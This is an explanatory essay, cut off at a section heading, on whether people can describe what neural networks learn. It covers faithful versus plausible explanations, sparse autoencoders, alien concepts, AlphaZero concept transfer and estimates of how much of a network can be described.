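# Whether people can describe what neural networks learn, and how to tell if an explanation is faithful

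## What does it mean for an explanation of a network to be faithful?

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks have learned and how they turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Engineers choose the form of the function and a training procedure, which changes the weights step by step until the outputs fit a body of data. Nobody chooses the patterns that the network comes to detect or use.

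These patterns exist in the network only as numbers. Researchers try to describe them in words, from a label for one small part ("this neuron responds to legal text") to an account of a whole computation. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network computes. Early work suggested that researchers could find such explanations by patient inspection, but large language models have turned out to be harder to read in this way. As Barez and colleagues recount, Zeiler and Fergus showed in 2014 that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges and the deeper layers more complex patterns. Other researchers soon found neurons in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

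### Activations, neurons and features

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes new lists of numbers, called activations, from earlier ones. In many layers, each position in the list belongs to a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. One common function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron's activation is a number that measures how strongly the neuron responds to the current token.

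The obvious way to describe a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they share, but often they share nothing that a person would recognise. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

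In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out one possible reason, the superposition hypothesis. A layer's 512 activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A network can also store a property along a direction between the axes, as a particular mixture of many neurons. Only 512 directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to the hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is present, those that overlap with it appear slightly present too. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features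 then seldom occur together.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. Two features, f₁ and f₂, each independently take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, has to store both. If we read +1 as the first feature, −1 as the second and 0 as neither, we are wrong only when both features are present, which has probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs when p = 0.01. A linear readout does much worse, recovering only half of each feature's variance however rare the features are. So if a linear readout fails to find a feature, the network may still have stored it.

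Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about their cause. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemantic neurons can arise. In their example, a single neuron can only be on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. The average prediction penalty is about 0.8 if the neuron marks one context and about 0.7 if it marks two, so training will favour the neuron with two meanings. Researchers still dispute how well superposition describes large trained networks.

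The word "feature" has no settled definition. In practice it means the unit a researcher tries to describe, either a neuron or a direction in the space of activations. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties of the input that people can understand, but decided against it because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

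### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features are directions between the neuron axes, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Let x be an activation, a list of n numbers. The SAE turns it into a longer list z of m numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

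```
encoder:   z = ReLU(E x + a)
decoder:   x̂ = D z + b
loss:      average of  ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)
```

E and D are tables of weights, a and b are lists of constants, and training adjusts all four. Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations, and together the columns form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by the matching number in z and adds up the results, so zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and its copy x̂. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE trades for fewer active features.

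Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on eight billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The 4,096 features they studied most closely included some for DNA sequences and others for Arabic script.

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Making a feature easier for a person to understand does not lower the loss. Researchers hope that sparse features will also be readable, but they must check this after training. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric of whether an SAE was working, found none that satisfied them, and relied partly on looking at the features and judging whether they made sense.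 To describe a feature, a person or a language model (the explainer) reads texts on which it is strongly active and writes down what they seem to have in common, so a label such as "Arabic script" is the explainer's hypothesis about the feature.

Good reconstruction does not show that the columns are the right ones either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen, with some features far more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best found 43%.

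### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A label that nobody has tested may still be plausible. The paper gives the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then explains another model's decisions. It will produce the sort of reasons people give, with no guarantee that the decisions were based on them. When a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with the supposed grounds for it, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than any other kind.

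An unfaithful explanation can still help people do their work. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their results improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

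Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because people who could see that an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Under this rule, people can still design an experiment on the network and read the result, but they can't count an explanation as faithful because it looks right to them. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and a single counterexample proves little. It is more useful to know how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs.

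Their definition has held up better than any method of measuring faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses it, but calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can approach it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions. Two common proxies, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive if it contains "superb" or "delightful", and an explanation attributes its verdict on a review containing both words to "superb". The explanation passes the sufficiency test because the verdict stays positive when every other word is deleted. It fails the comprehensiveness test because deleting only "superb" doesn't change the verdict, since "delightful" is still there.

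Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, but do not conclude that either measure is broken. They treat faithfulness as a single requirement that leaves several choices open, beginning with how to interpret the explanation's claim about the model. In the film review, for example, an explanation that cites "superb" is true if it means the word was enough, but false if it means the word was needed.

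### Same answers, different steps

One large choice of this kind is whether an explanation has to match only the network's outputs or also the way it reaches them. Here are two programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
def by_adding(n):
    total = 0
    for k in range(1, n + 1):
        total = total + k
    return total

def by_formula(n):
    product = n * (n + 1)
    return product // 2
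```

For n = 4, both programs return 10. The first computes the running totals 1, 3, 6 and 10, and the second halves 20. The explanation "it adds the numbers one after another" predicts every output of both programs for every positive n, but it correctly describes only how the first one works.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) name the two standards in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful over a given range of inputs to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's activations there. The explanation above is behaviourally faithful to both programs but explanatorily faithful only to `by_adding`.

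The difference matters when someone relies on the explanation beyond the cases already checked. Given n = −3, `by_adding` returns 0, because its loop never runs, while `by_formula` returns 3. The difference also matters for interventions, which change a value while the program runs. Adding 1 to the running total halfway through `by_adding` changes the answer from 10 to 11, but `by_formula` has no running total to change.

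Jacovi and Goldberg found that part of the literature on testing explanations assumes, without saying so, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two programs are a counterexample, and so are some trained networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some place the numbers around a circle and add the angles. Others, with a very similar design, average the two numbers' points on the circle and work out the answer from where the average falls. Many of these run several imperfect copies of this second method in parallel.

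However, whether two networks take "the same steps" depends on how finely one describes the steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both kinds of network differ in detail but carry out the same, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem (a classical method for reconstructing a number from its remainders). Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an explanation holds at some chosen level of precision, and that their definition, which uses the words "closely match", does not specify how to measure closeness.

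A faithful explanation also requires two other things. First, someone must turn an explanation in English into steps exact enough to run, since a sentence has no intermediate values to compare with the network's, and must divide the network into parts that can correspond to those steps, as *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) emphasises. Second, people must be able to follow the network's steps at all, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat as a conjecture.

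### What "this feature detects coffee" can mean

Most descriptions of features are only a few words long, and such a short description can mean several things. Someone who writes "this feature detects coffee" may mean that the feature responds when a text is about coffee, that it responds to nothing else, or that the network uses its activation as a sign of coffee. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

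To show that the feature responds to coffee, researchers must gather coffee texts without looking at the feature's activations, such as texts about espresso or instant powder, or a café scene that never uses the word "coffee". The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts on which it is active. Explainers usually see the texts with the highest activations, which cannot be used to measure sensitivity because they leave out every coffee text on which the feature is inactive. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied missed some Arabic text in this way. It was often inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different feature was active instead.

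A label such as "coffee" is specific if the feature responds to nothing else. To test this, researchers have to sample texts on which the feature is active, weakly as well as strongly, and count how many concern coffee. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active, so the label is close to exact for strong activations and mostly wrong for the weakest. They argue that strong activations affect the output more, which they can show for a one-layer model, but for larger models they can only show that it is likely.

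In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) combined both claims, taking a description to mean that a neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that fit it. They tested 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, all taken from the small group with the best scores. The neurons activated on 64% of the test strings that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fit the descriptions.

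Such counts also depend on what the word is taken to mean. "Coffee" might be the drink, the plant, a colour or a string of six letters. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of measures for descriptions, gives the example of a feature for the idiom "under someone's belt" that was described as "belt". The description looked accurate on ordinary text, because strong activations did occur with the word. It failed when a language model wrote new sentences from the description alone, because sentences about belts in general did not activate the feature much.

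Such observation cannot establish that the network uses the feature; that requires an intervention. An SAE learns from activations without information about what later layers do with them, so a feature could, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge, reflect a pattern in the training data that the network doesn't use. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic-script feature's contribution and ran the rest of the model, its predictions of Arabic characters got worse. Huang and colleagues swapped the activations of neurons between inputs, in tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is", and found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions.

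The claim that the network uses the feature *as a coffee signal* is stronger still, because a feature can affect the output for another reason, such as marking any talk of breakfast. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding under which an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activation to misrepresent. To test the last condition for coffee, researchers could run the network on a passage about tea, insert the activation from a passage about coffee, and see whether the network now treats the tea as coffee. A positive result would still concern an edited network, and Lamsiyah and colleagues note that explaining the unedited one takes further evidence. Shi and colleagues set out six grades of evidence for claims about features.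 The most demanding requires an explanation that predicts the results of interventions nobody used to develop it.

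## Do networks learn regularities that people cannot put into words?

Anyone who describes a feature assumes that suitable words exist. Training does not ensure this, because it reinforces whatever patterns improve a network's predictions, whether or not people have names for them.

A network might learn a regularity that has an ordinary name, such as Arabic script. It might also learn one that has no name but that a person could pick up from examples or write down as a formula, or one that no short statement could convey, even to a reader who studied it hard. There is good evidence that networks learn regularities with ordinary names, and some evidence that people can learn nameless ones. Showing that no short statement captures a regularity is much harder, because nobody can try every statement.

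### Why people and networks might share concepts

One argument that people can put what networks learn into words is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth divides into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can hold all the information that is relevant far from the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that people's everyday concepts are these summaries. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds and machines learn roughly the same summaries. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but an engineer needs only its angle of rotation to predict how it will affect the rest of a machine. If the hypothesis is right, a network that predicts the machine well will also use that angle, and people will already have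 a word for it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when one agent's concepts must translate into another's. They work with latent variables, which are quantities that a model does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Each variable must mediate between the observations, meaning that someone who knows its value learns nothing more about one observation from the other. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is also redundant, meaning that either observation alone is enough to work it out.

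In the first half of the proof, Bob can use either observation as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each observation alone, which is what redundancy means. In the second half, Bob's variable contains everything the two observations share, which includes anything Alice can learn from either one alone. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be determined from either of two distant portions, and once someone knows it, the details of one portion don't help predict the details of the other. So anyone who models the gas well has information that determines its temperature, even if they have no word for it.

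Variables of this kind do not always exist. Suppose two people report whether it rained, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. The weather explains why their reports are correlated, but neither report alone is enough to determine the weather, so "it rained" is not redundant. No other variable works either, because only a constant can be computed from each report separately and always give the same result. If each observation is instead a batch of 100 such reports, the majority in either batch is almost certainly right, and "it rained" comes close to meeting both conditions. That is enough for an approximate version of the theorem, so concepts translate reliably when the same information appears in many places in the world.

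The theorem has two limitations that matter for neural networks. It assumes that both agents make the same predictions, which is not true where a network outperforms people. For example, a chess program that beats every human player judges positions differently from them, and more accurately. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, and that translation could be far too complicated for anyone to follow.

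Wentworth and Lorell also point to signs that concepts converge in practice. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have had most of the concept before they heard the word. Engineers can graft parts of separately trained networks together, which would be surprising if each network represented the world in its own way. However, these networks mostly learned from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, so they may resemble one another because their training data share a source.

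AlphaZero is a better test, because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in its activations and found "many strong correspondences". This is some of the best evidence that a network can arrive at regularities that people have named without learning them from people.

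### Why some concepts might be alien

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if it affects a model's computation but nobody can translate it into terms people understand. An unfamiliar concept is not alien if someone could learn it with effort or a good explanation. According to their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, alien concepts are not a serious obstacle. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class", and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either form and leave it to others to define an explanatory complexity class. But they think the field depends on the weak form, and that a convincing case against it should lead researchers to reconsider their direction.

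Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer an analogy for Explanatory Optimism, taken from the physicist David Deutsch. Any universal computer can simulate any other, and perhaps there is a similar threshold beyond which one intelligence can understand any other. But simulating something is different from understanding it. Given enough paper and time, a person could carry out every multiplication in a language model by hand without learning why it produced a particular word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves call it a paradox that researchers know all the arithmetic in a network and still do not understand the network. The analogy therefore supports the idea that people can follow any network's steps one at a time, but Explanatory Optimism also requires that the steps compress into something a person can grasp.

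In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) picture some concepts as belonging only to people, some only to machines, and some to both. They expect even the shared concepts to differ on closer inspection. Their example is what researchers called the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather give it a label of its own, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

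They assume that human and machine concepts differ, but they answer the objection that this difference will disappear as models improve. Models have become much better at human tasks, so people and models now share more concepts. But they expect systems that surpass people to widen the gap again, since these systems can do things that people don't yet know how to do.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) gives two reasons to expect networks to learn different concepts from people. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate with one another, but the networks the paper discusses were not trained to communicate. People also face many different tasks, while a network with a single classification task can often succeed by using a shortcut. This argument is strongest for image classifiers. A language model learns to predict text that people wrote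 to communicate, so human concepts are among the patterns that will help it most.

### Regularities that already have names

To test any of this, researchers must define what counts as finding a human concept in a network. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when the model receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and removing or altering the part must remove or alter the concept's role in the model's predictions (functional role). These conditions closely match two of Harding's, that an activation must carry information about a property and that the network must use that information.

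Testing with concept activation vectors, a technique Freiesleben discusses, addresses both conditions. Researchers collect some images that show a concept, such as stripes, and some that do not. They record the network's activations for each image and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. They take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept's direction, then shift activations along it and see whether the network's predictions change. Using this technique, Kim and colleagues found in 2018 that one image classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women.

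Freiesleben gives two reasons for caution. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the direction may stand for orange rather than basketballs. The technique also cannot reveal a concept that people lack, because researchers have to name the concept and supply examples of it first.

A failed search for named concepts is also hard to interpret. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could recover human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy from the deeper layers, which drive its superior play. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". The drop shows that familiar concepts become harder to find,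 but it doesn't show what has replaced them. The deeper layers may have combined the human concepts into something that a strong player could learn, dropped information that no longer mattered for choosing a move, or stored the concepts in a form that the researchers' readout missed.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He is more sceptical that single neurons represent them, because removing a neuron that is active on some concept often has little effect on performance. He also speculates that, for prediction alone, probably many more non-human concepts are useful than human ones.

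### A regularity that makes sense only as a formula

The small networks that learn to add on a clock face show how a regularity can be meaningless in everyday terms and exact in mathematical ones. Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did it in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The network turned each number into sines and cosines and combined them with identities from school trigonometry. On a clock with 12 hours, the method looks like this:

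```
angle per hour:      w = 360° / 12 = 30°
each number a:       cos(wa)  and  sin(wa)
combine a and b:     cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
                     sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
score for answer c:  cos(w(a+b−c))
```

In the sum 8 + 6, the numbers sit at 240° and 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which correspond to 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, and every other answer gets a lower score.

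But the answers 1 and 3 come close, with scores of 0.87. The network widened the gap by using several values of w at once and adding the scores. For example, if a second set of sines and cosines uses 150° per hour, the right answer scores 2 in total and the best wrong answer scores 1.

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that computes cos(150° × a), without knowing its formula, and sees that the inputs that activate it most are 0, then 5 and 7. Those numbers have no obvious property in common, so the researcher might reasonably label the feature "uninterpretable". The formula describes the same feature completely in one line, because it gives the researcher a vocabulary in which the pattern is simple.

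Mathematicians had developed this vocabulary long before anyone trained a neural network, and the task was small enough for researchers to recognise that it applied. A large language model might use regularities that would be just as simple to describe in mathematics that nobody has thought to apply, or that nobody has invented yet.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn a regularity from examples without having a formula for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

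AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that tries out possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose in a given position with others it had explored and rejected. They looked for a direction in the network's activations, involving as few neurons as possible, along which the chosen continuation scored higher than the rejected ones at each step. Such a direction may represent the idea behind the chosen continuation.

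They then kept only the candidates that were both new and teachable. A direction counted as new if it contained information found in AlphaZero's own games but not in human games. The researchers had some reason to think that such directions existed, because in two late layers of the network, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than those from grandmasters' games. To test whether a concept was teachable, they checked whether studying examples of it helped a second AI agent improve faster on relevant positions.

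The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves, and the researchers tested them again. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one example position, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

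Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warn that any label oversimplifies it. A player who read the label without seeing the examples would be unlikely to find the queen's retreat. The grandmasters seem to have learned something that the researchers could not put into a sentence.

This is limited evidence that people can learn machine concepts that have no name. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small. It compared four players before and after a lesson, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice or a growing feel for the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. More importantly, the researchers had already discarded the candidate concepts that a second AI agent could not learn, so we can infer very little from the players' success about what share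 of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose that researchers coin new words for machine concepts that are harder to point to than a position on a chessboard. They accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept at length. But people who had to replace "house" with its full definition every time would struggle to talk about houses, and could not build on the word to form others such as "houseboat". They argue that a useful new word must be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative.

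To teach a language model a new word, researchers first add a token to its vocabulary. The model represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers collect prompts that end with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", where the new token fills the blank, and pair them with answers that have some property. They then adjust only the new token's embedding until the model tends to produce such answers. Since nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

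Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this on Gemma, a small open model from Google. They chose seven simple properties, trained a new word for each on 700 questions, and tested it on 100 others. They also asked the model to explain each word, though it had seen only answers that had the property, never a definition. In a test they call plug-in evaluation, they replaced the coined word in the prompt with the explanation and measured whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. The table shows what share of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples each method closed. A stronger model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about the word.

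| Property of the answers | Coined word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions worked nearly as well as the coined words, so the model could often put into English what it had learned from examples. But for one coined word, the method did not find the simple and complete description "Use the word 'like' very often." If researchers had met this word without knowing how it was made, they might have concluded that its meaning was hard to express.

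The score for wrong answers shows the opposite error. The description closed more than the whole gap, but it called for replies made of random strings, misspellings and single words from a small list. A judge who rates wrongness will give such replies high marks, but the description describes the word poorly, because the word's training examples were ordinary incorrect answers.

Hewitt and colleagues also found what they call machine-only synonyms, words that affect a model in ways people would not expect. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that made it answer in one sentence, its suggestions included "lack". They then asked for "a lack answer", and the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of replies from Gemini, a larger model from the same company, from 37 sentences to 4.

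The word "lack" suggests that something is missing, which partly explains its effect, so this example need not show that the model has an alien vocabulary. Some of the other odd synonyms probably come from how the researchers created the new words. They started each one from the embedding of an existing word, and chose "single" for the "like" and flattery properties. Gemma's synonyms included "solitary" and "lone" for the "like" property and "unique" and "unrivaled" for the flattery property, which look like traces of "single".

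All seven properties had ordinary names to begin with, so the experiment tests whether a model can describe what people already know. In another part of the study, the researchers trained a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. This property is closer to a machine concept, because it has an exact mathematical definition but a person could not easily say what such answers have in common. Gemma produced suitable answers 67% of the time with the coined word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. So a coined word can pass a concept from one model to another even if no person learns what it means.

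Not knowing a word can also cause trouble when the concept is familiar. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that replacing a single word in a sentence with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation performance on average.

### Image patterns that look like noise

The best candidates for regularities that people cannot describe come from image classifiers. In a well-known example, researchers add a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. People see no difference, but the classifier labels the altered picture a gibbon. This could be a flaw in the network that does not reflect any real regularity in the images.

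Ilyas and colleagues tested that idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They made tiny changes to a photograph of, say, a dog until a trained classifier called it a cat, then labelled the altered picture "cat". They did the same throughout a training set. To a person, the resulting photographs look mislabelled. They then trained a new network only on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It performed well, and so did networks with different designs.

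The new network could only have learned to recognise real cats from the tiny changes, because everything else in those pictures showed some other animal. So the changes must contain regularities that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats and that networks use to identify them. Ilyas and colleagues call these regularities non-robust features, because a change too small for people to notice can reverse them.

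As Freiesleben says, it is an open question whether people could ever describe non-robust features. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape, and on local shape more than global shape. For example, a particular texture may be a good sign of a sweater, even though people use other cues that they can recognise from further away. If non-robust features are textures of this kind, researchers might be able to measure them and write down a formula, just as physicists can describe X-rays without being able to see them.

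### What could show that a regularity is indescribable?

Whether a regularity can be described depends on the standard used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that the best explanation depends on which concepts the audience already has and how much precision it needs. The standard should also limit length, since otherwise a printout of all the weights would count as a description. A regularity is then indescribable if no statement below a certain length, in a vocabulary that people know or could learn, predicts the feature's behaviour to a certain accuracy.

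Most conceivable patterns are indescribable in this sense because there are far more patterns than short descriptions. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words, while a feature that is either on or off can divide 1,000 texts into two groups in about 10³⁰¹ ways. Even if every string described a different division, fewer than one division in 10²⁰⁷ would have an exact 20-word description.

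But nearly all of those divisions are random, and a random division contains no regularity to describe. Networks can memorise random labels perfectly, and the only way to state what they have learned is then to list each example with its label. This matters to anyone who wants to describe everything in a network, but it does not help settle whether some patterns carry over to new data and still have no short description.

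It is easy to imagine a regularity that people cannot put into words. A spam filter could give each of 10,000 words a small weight, add up the weights of the words in a message, and flag the message if the total is high enough. Anyone could print out the rule and apply it by hand. But if the weights follow no simple pattern, nobody could write a sentence that predicts which messages the filter flags much better than "it flags messages that contain a lot of spammy words". The filter works on new messages and every step is easy to understand, but the full rule is too long to hold in mind.

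A new word would not solve this problem by itself. Anyone can call the filter's rule "blick" and truthfully say that the filter detects blick, but nobody else will know what that means until they have learned the 10,000 weights. Since the word's meaning still has to be taught, it makes sense to measure how many examples, or how long an explanation, a person needs before they can predict what the feature will do on cases they have not seen.

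An experiment could test whether people can learn a regularity that a network has found. People and a second network would study the same material and take the same test, and the people would also get formulas, measuring instruments and plenty of time. If the second network learned quickly while people did no better than guessing after every kind of lesson, that would be good evidence that the regularity is beyond them. Ilyas and colleagues did the machine half of such an experiment, and new networks did learn from pictures that look mislabelled to people. The AlphaZero study did a human half, and people did learn, but the researchers had selected the concepts as teachable.

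Even if people clearly failed to describe a regularity, that would not prove it indescribable. Most people would fail to describe the feature that responds to 0, 5 and 7 until someone thought of cosines. Mathematicians have also long known that no procedure can find the shortest description of every possible body of data. Finding a short description proves that a regularity is describable, but no comparable discovery would prove the opposite, so confidence that a regularity is indescribable has to build slowly, from many serious attempts that fail.

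The evidence is also lopsided, because researchers tend to look for concepts they already have and often use methods that can find only those. Concept activation vectors require examples that a person has chosen, so they would miss an alien concept. The AlphaZero study could have found one, since its filter required only that a second AI agent could learn the concept, but it tested selected concepts from one game on four of the world's best players. The success of such methods is therefore weak evidence for Explanatory Optimism, even in the form that requires people to understand only most of what a network does. Testing that form requires measuring how much of the network's overall behaviour the available descriptions account for.

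## How much of a trained network can be described today?

Estimates of the share of a language model's neurons that people can describe range from under 2% to about 90%. An OpenAI team produced the lower estimate in 2023. Nick Cammarata, a member of that team who had since moved to the interpretability research company Goodfire, published the higher one in October 2026. The two estimates come from different models and tools, and the OpenAI team also used a stricter test.

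### Two low estimates from 2023

In OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, GPT-4 described the neurons in GPT-2 XL. A model then predicted each neuron's activations from its description alone. For 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, the predictions accounted for more than half of the variation in activation. That is 1.7%, the share Cammarata gives in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* for the project's most generous measure.

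A neuron could fail this test because it had no short description, because GPT-4 missed a good one, or because the predicting model applied a good one badly. So 1.7% is the share of neurons that this procedure could describe in 2023, and people might have been able to describe many more.

In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, published the same year, a human rater looked at texts from across a neuron's range of activation, proposed an explanation and scored it out of 14. The score combined the rater's confidence in the explanation, its specificity, and how well it fitted the neuron's activations and effect on the model's predictions. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis, while the median SAE feature that Bricken and colleagues found in the same model scored 12. Much of the field went on to study SAE features instead of neurons.

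### What sparse autoencoders leave out

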